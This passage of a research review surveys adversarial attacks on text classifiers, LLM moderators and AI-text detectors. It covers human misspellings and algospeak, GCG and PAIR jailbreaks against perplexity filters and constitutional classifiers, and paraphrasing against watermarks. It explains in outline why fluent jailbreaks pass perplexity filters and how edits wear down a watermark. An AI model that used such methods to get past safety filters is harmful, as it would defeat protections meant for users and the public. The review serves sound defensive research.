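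The researchers compared the attack with three programs that invent misspellings by rule. VIPER adds accents to letters, DeepWordBug uses look-alike characters, and TextBugger imitates typing errors, for example by swapping letters. The table shows the average success rate over the three tasks. In every case, a filter first converted accented and look-alike characters to plain letters. "Corrected" means that the spelling corrector NeuSpell then processed the text.

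| Source of the spellings | BERT | BERT, corrected | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ANTHRO) | 75% | 63% | 87% | 84% |
| TextBugger | 81% | 69% | 81% | 64% |
| VIPER | 6% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 4% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The simple filter alone defeated VIPER and DeepWordBug. On average over both classifiers, the corrector lowered the success rate of TextBugger by 14.7 percentage points and of the human spellings by only 7.5. Le and colleagues explain that correctors rely on fixed lists and rules, and human spellings vary too much for those to cover.

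The human spellings resisted the corrector better than TextBugger did only on RoBERTa, where they lost 3 points and TextBugger lost 18. On BERT, the corrector weakened both attacks by about 12 points. The version of BERT in the study ignores capital letters, so spellings like "democRATs" can work only on RoBERTa. Much of the human spellings' advantage may therefore come from capitals that the corrector left in place. Running RoBERTa on lower-case text would test this.

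The paper's abstract gives higher success rates, about 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa. These are for a combined attack that could use either human spellings or TextBugger's, so they do not measure how well human spellings work alone.

The human spellings did look more authentic. Of TextBugger's misspellings of offensive words, 52% were in use on Reddit and 7% appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. For ANTHRO's, the figures were 82% and 56%. When crowd workers and professional annotators compared the two attacks' versions of the same texts, they picked the one with human spellings significantly more often as closer to the original meaning and as more likely to be a person's writing. TextBugger's changes can hide a word from readers as well as from detectors, as when "garbage" becomes "gabrage".

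A detector of machine-made misspellings would find little to flag in a spelling that people commonly use, but Le and colleagues did not test such a detector. FGWS, which swaps whole words for synonyms, would be a poor choice for that test. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) leaves FGWS out of tests on two misspelling attacks because FGWS cannot find synonyms for some of the altered words.

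### How much the program's choice contributes

Le and colleagues replaced words at random with human spellings and ran the texts through Perspective, a toxicity detector that news sites and online platforms use. The detector's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when a quarter of each sentence was changed, and to 0.82 when half was changed. Le and colleagues call this score precision, but they report using 200 toxic texts, so it is probably the share that Perspective flagged. The combined attack, in which a program chose each spelling, lowered the score to 0.12.

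Human spellings therefore have a limited effect when placed at random. Real users are presumably somewhere in between, because they disguise the words they expect a filter to look for and can see whether a post stays up. This study did not measure how often they succeed.

Two defences worked well against the human spellings. Training BERT on disguised words from a separate collection of news comments reduced the attack's success rate from 71–82% to 30–41%. The attack succeeded 2–15% of the time against a classifier that reads only the sound codes. However, this classifier can miss TextBugger's misspellings, because they often change how a word sounds. The combined attack beat it 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% of the time on cyberbullying.

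In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) later published a test set of disguised words that people had written and checked. They report that these words differ from the program-made ones in earlier collections, which is a reason not to judge a moderation system on program-made misspellings alone.

### Language models as moderators

BERT is small by current standards, and a large language model can often work out a disguised word from its context. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested seven large language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. Algospeak is wording that people adopt so that readers understand a message but automatic moderation misses it.

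The researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, and GPT-4o identified the words in each that most strongly marked it as misinformation. A researcher then disguised between one and five of these words using each of seven methods, including respelling, abbreviation, pictures and code words, to produce 700 messages. The models had to classify whether each message contained misinformation and, in a separate task, restore the original words.

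Fillies and colleagues describe the writer's problem as choosing the amount of disguise d that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d)),

where U(d) is the share of readers who still understand the message and D(d) is the probability that the moderator flags it. Both fall as the disguise increases, so the best choice lies somewhere between plain language and a private code.

Familiar respellings, such as a digit in place of a letter, did little to prevent detection. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level of disguise, and spellings that kept the sound of a word had little effect on most of the models. Code words were much more effective, and a few of them made each model miss most of the statements. But they also made the messages hard to understand, and GPT-4o-mini could restore a single code word in only about 40% of cases.

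The study used language models in place of human readers, so it did not measure U(d) for people. People who already share a code would understand the messages easily, and outsiders might do no better than the models. Some of the missed statements may also not have been errors. The models had to judge each message on its own, and once unrelated words replace the key terms, the sentence may no longer make the false claim to anyone who doesn't know the code.

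Results for Chinese are less encouraging for moderators. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) reports that all nine language models it tested missed more toxic text once the text was altered. The size of the drop depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 81% to 73% with one prompt and from 77% to 44% with another. For Korean, *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs ordinary sentences with disguised versions. Models trained on these pairs got better at recognising disguised toxic text and did as well as before on undisguised text.

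## Filters for machine-written prompts to language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer such a request anyway. It is an adversarial input because the chatbot should have refused, and usually a targeted one because the attacker wants the answer to a particular question.

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, so researchers knew from the start that human-written prompts can work. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers later turned to automatic methods because collecting prompts by hand is slow. One of those methods left an obvious trace in its prompts, and defenders built filters to detect it.

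### Why automatic search produced gibberish

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It adds a string of tokens to a request the model is supposed to refuse, then keeps replacing them with others that make a refusal less likely. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that this takes 513,000 model evaluations.

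This search doesn't favor grammar or sense, and very few of the possible strings of tokens are readable sentences, so the program nearly always ends up with a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. The attacker has little reason to mind, since people don't usually check what users type into a chatbot. But a program can easily measure how strange the text is.

### Measuring how unusual a text is

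The usual measure is perplexity, which describes how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs over all the tokens and p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.2, the mean negative logarithm is 1.61 and the perplexity is exp(1.61) = 5. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is exp(6.91) = 1,000.

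A simple filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Like frequency-guided detection of swapped words, it flags unusual wording, but perplexity also depends on context, so a common word in an odd place raises it.

Perplexity depends on the average log-probability of a prompt's tokens, so likely tokens can offset a passage of very unlikely ones. If half of a prompt's tokens have a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.001, its perplexity is only exp(4.26) ≈ 71. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which divides the prompt into stretches of ten tokens and flags the prompt if the perplexity of any stretch is too high.

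### How well the filters worked in 2023

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, an early open language model, to score three kinds of prompt: 1,407 they generated with GCG, 79 human-written jailbreaks from a public collection, and about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including questions, instructions and conversations with GPT-4.

Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These ordinary prompts were often single words or short phrases, and the causes of their high perplexity included foreign words, mathematics, program code and misspellings. A threshold on perplexity alone would therefore reject many harmless prompts.

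GCG prompts are also long, because they consist of a full request with a string added to it. Alon and Kamfonas used this to train a classifier on both perplexity and length. They compared it with two simple thresholds by a score called F2:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F2 gives more weight to recall.

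| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

In the test set, the two-feature classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts and none of the 23 human-written ones. According to the paper's text, every missed prompt was human-written, but its table also lists four missed GCG prompts. The 94.2% figure hides the failure on human-written prompts because they made up only 6% of the attacks in the test. If half had been human-written, the classifier would have caught about 49% of all attacks.

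The published scores imply only one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts in the test set. However, all the machine-made attacks came from one program run with similar settings, so the classifier had to recognise only a narrow range of perplexities and lengths.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language. All of those requests therefore passed the filter, which could catch only the strings that GCG added. Across five small chatbots, the simple filter let through at most 1% of the GCG prompts and the windowed filter let through none.

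The filters also flagged ordinary instructions. On average, the simple filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which chatbot's probabilities it used. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one in ten harmless prompts untenable, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to a second defence instead.

They then changed the search to also penalise high perplexity. Carlini and Wagner had shown that this approach usually defeats image detectors, but here it was hard to meet both aims at once. The best version they describe got past the chatbot's refusals 52% of the time, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% could have done both. Jain and colleagues warned that defenders might lose this advantage if someone found a better way to search over text.

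They did not run human-written jailbreaks through the filter. Alon and Kamfonas did, but they did not check whether those prompts still worked on a chatbot.

### Fluent prompts from people and programs

Chao and colleagues tested the filter and the chatbot together. They used 100 harmful requests and four ways of making jailbreaks, and a separate language model judged whether each attack had worked. The table gives the success rates on Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023.

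| How the prompt was made | No filter | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Search over tokens (GCG) | 80% | 3% |
| Another language model wrote it (PAIR) | 69% | 69% |
| A person wrote one template for all requests | 90% | 90% |
| A person wrote a template and a program searched for added tokens | 89% | 88% |

The filter stopped nearly all the GCG prompts and had no effect on the human-written template. It measures how unusual the wording is, so it misses harmful requests that people write in ordinary sentences. The prompts in the last row were partly machine-made but passed almost as often as the human-written template, probably because the fluent template made their wording less unusual on average.

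Passing the filter did not guarantee success. The same human-written template failed on every request to Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with or without the filter, so the protection came from the chatbots themselves. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so popular.

These success rates are also lower bounds, because Chao and colleagues reused prompts made for the unprotected chatbot, and an attacker who knew about the filter could tailor prompts to it.

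The result for PAIR reveals a second weakness, which is that a language model writes fluent prompts by default, without the gibberish that the filter relies on. Chao and colleagues' leaderboard dates GCG to July 2023 and PAIR to October 2023, so gibberish was a reliable sign of an automatic attack for only a few months.

The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) reports that low-perplexity attacks attracted more attention because so many defences filter out high-perplexity prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint that attacks must now satisfy. Gilmer and colleagues had described this kind of adaptation in general terms.

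Some researchers have continued to refine tests of a prompt's form. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that flags individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token to find disguised text. Such tests may still be useful as a first check that takes little compute, but they can't catch a harmful request written in plain, fluent language.

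Attackers also don't need a program to get past current defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert humans routinely outperform existing automatic attacks on language models.

### Classifiers that judge the content

A defender can instead check what a prompt requests or what the chatbot answers, whoever wrote the prompt. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes how prompt filters first measured perplexity, then looked for harmful meaning, and later used language models to work out the user's intention. The later filters can catch fluent attacks, but those that use a language model take much more computation.

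*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed tests of this approach by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. The researchers start from written rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow high-school chemistry but not the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of both kinds, and a program adds variety by translating and rephrasing them. The researchers then train one classifier to check prompts and another to check the chatbot's answer as it is written, so that the system can stop the answer partway through.

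In the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a subject, and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But this early version of the filter also refused far too many harmless requests.

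A later version refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It increased refusals in normal use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. But this test was automated, so the strong result against people comes from the earlier version and the low rate of false alarms from the later one.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on a successor that reads the prompt and the answer together, which helps when an answer looks harmless without its question. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

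| System | High-risk attacks found | Queries by testers | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The improvement from the first row to the second could easily be due to chance. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk attacks instead of two.

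The final version adds a low-compute check on the chatbot's internal values and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The system in the last row had passed the same test, but expert testers outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A universal jailbreak for the final version may therefore still exist.

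A disguise that gets past the classifiers can still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. With two jailbreaks that had worked against the older classifiers, it scored 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two scores suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that lowers the score less.

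All these figures come from the company that makes the classifiers. But hundreds of people tried to beat the early version and could earn money by doing so. Their attempts are a much more relevant test of human attacks than 23 prompts from a public collection.

The false-alarm rates are harder to compare. The 0.05% rate is more than 100 times lower than those of the 2023 perplexity filters, but the classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few conversations touch on those subjects. The rate for people who work in chemistry or biology could be much higher. A developer who wanted to block other harmful content would have to write new rules and train the classifiers on them, and each added subject would cause more false alarms.

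## AI-written text edited by people

A detector of AI-written text is meant to establish whether a machine wrote the text, so it fails if it passes an essay that a chatbot wrote and a student then reworded. By contrast, a spoofing detector that accepts live speech spoken through a tube is still right about where the sound came from.

The roles are also reversed from the tube study, where a program made the plan and a person carried it out. Here a person edits text that a program produced, perhaps guided only by a sense of what sounds like a machine.

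With enough editing, a text becomes the editor's own, but nobody has settled how much editing that takes. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) notes that most studies examine only whether a language model generated a text, although people also edit such text or mix it with their own. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) treats a text as content combined with expression. A person who edits a chatbot's essay keeps most of the machine's content and replaces some of its expression. Schools could therefore reach different verdicts on the same essay, depending on whether they forbid borrowed ideas or borrowed wording.

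### Classifiers, likelihoods and watermarks

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. OpenAI's 2019 detector, for instance, is a RoBERTa model trained to recognise GPT-2's output. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that such detectors need retraining for each new language model.

Other detectors need no labelled examples. Like the perplexity filters for prompts, they use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. But they flag text that is too predictable, because language models tend to choose likely words. DetectGPT makes slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether a model assigns the original a higher probability than the copies, as it usually does for its own output. Binoculars compares the perplexities that two related models give a text.

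A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds by changing how the model picks its words. It can give much stronger evidence than the other methods, but only if the developer cooperates. A user can avoid it by switching to a model without one.

### Expert editors and machine editors

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of editing by people and by language models. The researchers took 2,187 prompts with human-written answers and had one of ten open language models answer each. The tasks included creative writing, summaries and questions. Twenty-five experienced editors, all native English speakers, then corrected and improved the machine answers. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o edited the same answers with three different instructions each. The resulting dataset has nine texts per prompt, or 19,683 in total.

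The researchers report each detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows how well some of the detectors separated the human answers from each kind of machine answer.

| Detector | Unedited | Edited by experts | Edited by Llama 3.1 | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
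| Binoculars | 83.9% | 61.2% | 79.9% | 78.2% |
| Average log probability, Qwen2-7B | 87.8% | 78.0% | 84.5% | 81.3% |
| DetectGPT, Qwen2-7B | 72.8% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 69.9% |
| DetectLLM likelihood ratio, Falcon-7B | 76.7% | 68.4% | 64.7% | 68.3% |
| MAGE (classifier) | 73.7% | 64.1% | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| AIGC MPU (classifier) | 70.5% | 50.7% | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa-large (classifier) | 62.9% | 48.8% | 48.6% | 53.7% |

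Artemova and colleagues conclude that expert editing evades detection, while texts edited by language models are unlikely to pass as human. The results for Binoculars fit this conclusion well, as its score fell by 23 percentage points when experts edited the text and only 4 to 6 when a language model did. The difference is smaller for most of the other detectors, and the DetectLLM ratio lost no more to expert editing than to model editing. Average log probability, the simplest method in the table, still scored 78% on the experts' texts. Expert editing made detection harder, but "evades" is too strong for that detector.

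Entropy, another measure of predictability, separated the texts well but in the opposite direction, though the researchers also dismiss it as no better than guessing. With Qwen2-7B, it scored 10.4% on unedited text and 17.7% on expert-edited text, where guessing would score 50%. Reversing the measure would give 89.6% and 82.3%, better than any detector in the study. This is unlikely to be a fluke, because entropy scored below 50% with all four language models that the researchers used to calculate it on these texts.

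The editors were asked to fix errors and improve the style, not to evade detection, and they did not see detector scores. They were supposed to change 20% to 40% of each answer, but by the researchers' measure they changed about 70% on average, because rewriting a passage was often easier than repairing it. Someone who edited to avoid detection and could check each draft against a detector might do better with fewer changes.

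An AUROC also doesn't show how many edited texts would go undetected at a threshold a school could use. Artemova and colleagues tested only freely available detectors and name the lack of commercial ones as a limitation.

### How a watermark test counts words

The best-known watermark for text marks part of the vocabulary at each step. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

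1. The previous token sets a random number generator, which puts a fraction γ of all tokens on a "green list".
2. The program raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often.
3. The detector, which knows the rule, works out the green list for each position again and counts how many of the tokens are on it.

A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens at about the rate γ. If g of the T tokens in a text are green, the test calculates

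z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. The table gives invented examples with γ = 0.25, the value in most of the experiments.

| Text | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z | Chance of a human text scoring this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80 | 50 | 4.9 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 200 tokens, edited | 62 | 50 | 2.0 | about 1 in 40 |
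| 800 tokens, edited to the same degree | 248 | 200 | 3.9 | about 1 in 22,000 |

For the first row, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.12, so z = (80 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 4.9. Both edited texts have 31% green tokens. With four times as much text, the excess of green tokens grows fourfold but the standard deviation doubles, so z doubles.

Editing weakens the watermark because a word the editor adds is on the green list only by chance. The new word also changes the green list for the next token, which may lose its mark even if the editor leaves it alone. But wherever the editor keeps a phrase, the marks inside it survive. To remove the watermark completely without knowing the rule that sets the list, the editor would have to avoid reusing any of the original's word sequences.

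If the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε), the text needs about

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

tokens to reach a given z. In the edited example, ε is 0.24. A threshold that wrongly flags one human text in 100,000 requires a z of about 4.26, and therefore about 950 tokens. If the checker accepts one false alarm in 100, about 280 tokens are enough. In a school with 10,000 honest essays, that would be the difference between probably accusing nobody and accusing about 100 students.

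### Fourteen people against a watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had 14 graduate students, all experienced writers, try to remove the watermark from AI-written passages by paraphrasing them while keeping the length and meaning. Each student received different passages, which the chatbot Vicuna had written in answer to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The students were paid, and the best could win one of three $100 gift certificates. An automatic measure of similarity confirmed that their versions kept the meaning.

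The students weakened the watermark more than the two paraphrasing programs in the same study did. Even so, the test detected it after about 800 tokens on average, with a threshold that would wrongly flag one human text in 100,000. The test needs only about 50 tokens when the text is unedited.

This is good evidence that paraphrasing by hand seldom removes every trace of the watermark. It is less reassuring for a teacher checking one short essay, because 800 tokens are roughly 600 English words, and the human-written student essays in Bao, Rong and colleagues' collection average 241 words. The 800 tokens are also an average, so detection would take more text from some writers. The students knew there was a watermark but not how it worked, and the paper does not mention any feedback from the detector. Feedback would probably have helped them find the phrases that still carried the watermark.

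People can also attack a watermark by making human text look machine-written. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model many times to learn roughly which words it tended to produce after which others. Text written using this information lowered the detector's AUROC from 99.8% to 1.3%. They suggest that someone could use this method to write offensive text and have it blamed on the model's developer.

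A different kind of detector stores everything a chatbot writes and looks for close matches. It is even easier to turn against an innocent writer. A malicious teacher could ask the chatbot to paraphrase a student's own essay. The paraphrase would enter the database, and the student's original would match it. This attack worked every time in Sadasivan and colleagues' test.

### A limit on every detector

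Sadasivan and colleagues also proved that no detector can do well if human and machine text are too similar. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, TV. This is the largest gap, over all possible collections of texts, between the probability that a machine text belongs to the collection and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if people and machines write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

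At any threshold, a detector flags some collection of texts. The share of machine texts it catches therefore cannot exceed the share of human texts it flags by more than TV. Applying this at every threshold limits the area under the curve:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine texts is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, it catches at most 21% of machine texts.

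The theorem doesn't establish how small TV is for real text, and nobody can measure that directly because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting all tokens into five groups, and found that larger models were closer to human text. This supports the trend for one old family of models, but the grouping discards nearly everything a detector could use. Developers also train today's chatbots to answer in a particular style, which may move their output away from typical human writing even as their abilities improve. Watermarks are designed to increase TV, so the limit can be close to 1 for watermarked text.

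Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but reply that a checker often has more than one sample. If a social media account has posted hundreds of messages, the relevant distance is between hundreds of human messages and hundreds of machine ones. That distance approaches 1 exponentially as the number of messages grows, however small the distance for one message, provided it is not zero. To reach an AUROC of a when the distance for a single sample is δ, the best detector needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to

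(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − a)).

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. Longer texts help in the same way as more samples do, but sentences in one text depend on each other, so they add less evidence than separate texts would.

In an experiment with news and Wikipedia passages, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. This gain is surprisingly large, because 73% would rise to only about 81% if the scores followed bell curves and the second text added as much independent evidence as the first. Something else in the set-up may have contributed, such as the same passages appearing in both training and test pairs. In the researchers' more ordinary tests with longer texts, ready-made detectors also improved, from about 50% to 90%.

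The two results are compatible, and which one matters more depends on how much text the checker has. A platform can collect an account's posts for months, but an admissions officer may have only one essay. The reply also assumes that all the samples come from the same source. That assumption fails if a student writes some essays, edits a chatbot's draft for others and mixes the two in another. Pooling that student's essays could hide the one that a machine wrote.

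### Newer detectors on text that people edited

Bao, Rong and colleagues hired five people to disguise 250 AI-written texts. Most of the texts came from newer models than those in *Beemo*, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The editors, all native Chinese speakers, replaced words with synonyms, changed the grammar of sentences and reordered paragraphs, altering more than half of each text. A likelihood detector called Fast-Detect still identified these texts with high accuracy. The researchers conclude that commercial rewriting tools are the greater threat.

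This seems to contradict *Beemo*, where expert editing reduced Binoculars' AUROC to 61%. Differences in the editing could explain this. The *Beemo* editors worked in their native language and decided for themselves what read badly, while the five editors followed a fixed procedure of substituting synonyms and rearranging text. The language models, topics and text lengths also differed. Running the same detector on texts of similar length from both collections would help show which differences matter.

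Fast-Detect's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.627 across all six kinds of disguise in the study, but people edited only 250 of the 4,000 disguised texts, or about 6%, so this drop does not measure the effect of human editing alone. The same limitation applies to the overall result for Triospect, the researchers' own detector. Triospect asks a language model to simplify a text, which removes much of the wording but keeps the content, and to rewrite it on another topic, which changes the content but keeps much of the wording. It then scores the original and both new versions. At a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, Triospect caught 44% of the disguised texts, compared with 31% for Fast-Detect.

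Human editing was also expensive. The 250 texts cost about $2,000, or $8 each, while three commercial tools rewrote 765 texts for about $500, or 65 cents each. Price matters far more to someone who wants to post thousands of fake reviews than to a student with one essay.

Another approach gives a degree of machine involvement instead of a yes or no. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, trained a model to estimate, for each word, whether an AI system edited it and how strongly. Averaging over the words gives a score

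S = Q × M,

where Q is the share of words affected and M is the average strength of the changes to them. They trained it on human texts that an AI system had edited, and then tried it on machine texts that people had edited.

Human editing usually lowered the model's score. The score fell in 66.5% or 70.4% of the *Beemo* pairs, depending on the training data, and in 78.0% or 96.8% of the pairs in LAMP, a collection of AI-written texts edited by professional writers. In LAMP, one version of the model's score fell by 0.309 inside the passages the writers had changed and by 0.106 elsewhere. When people revised human drafts, the average score stayed at about 0.011, so revision alone did not explain the drops.

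In roughly three out of ten *Beemo* pairs, expert editing did not lower the score. Even where the score fell, the text would not necessarily pass as human. Bao, Ren and colleagues report the changes in score but not how many edited texts crossed a threshold. They advise against deciding misconduct cases on the score alone.

### False alarms on human writing

A detector's misses are only half of its record. For the leading commercial detectors, recent tests put the false rejection rate (FRR) very low on texts that no AI system has touched:

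| Study | Human texts | Detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) | 5,000 scientific abstracts | Pangram | 1 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) | 20,100 web pages from a control period | Pangram 4 | 2 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) | 200 texts of several kinds | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 |

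The first two results are strong evidence because the samples are large. A detector that raises no false alarms on 200 texts could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

These figures do not cover AI text that people have edited, and a school that wants to catch such text cannot assume the very low false-alarm rates in the table. Both detectors can also label a text "mixed", which would presumably often fit a chatbot's draft that a student has reworked. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before the release of ChatGPT. They labelled few of these essays "AI". GPTZero's FRR rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. Pangram's was also much higher when they counted "mixed".

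Editing can also change how detectors classify fully human work. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editing. Some detectors scored the edited versions as more likely to be AI-written, and others scored them as less likely. Detectors based on simple token statistics had high false rejection rates and often became more likely to flag a text after editing, while those that compare likelihoods did better. An author who pays an editor to improve his English could raise his risk of a false accusation with one detector and lower it with another.

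### Rewriting by machines

Tests of automatic rewriting don't show how well editing by people evades detectors, because no person edits the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts that had been run through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. These tools are cheap and fast, so most people who want to hide AI text have little reason to edit it by hand.

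The same study found that when AI lightly edited real abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had earlier found that when a small language model made extremely minor edits to human texts, GPTZero flagged 65% of them and Pangram 43%. These flags are false alarms for a journal that allows authors to correct their grammar with AI, but not for one that forbids any use of AI.

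Some readers can recognise AI text even after automatic rewriting. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often wrote with chatbots judged 300 articles, some of which a program had paraphrased or humanized. Their majority vote was wrong about only one. It would be useful to know how well they would judge AI text edited by skilled people, who can remove the signs of machine writing that these readers notice.
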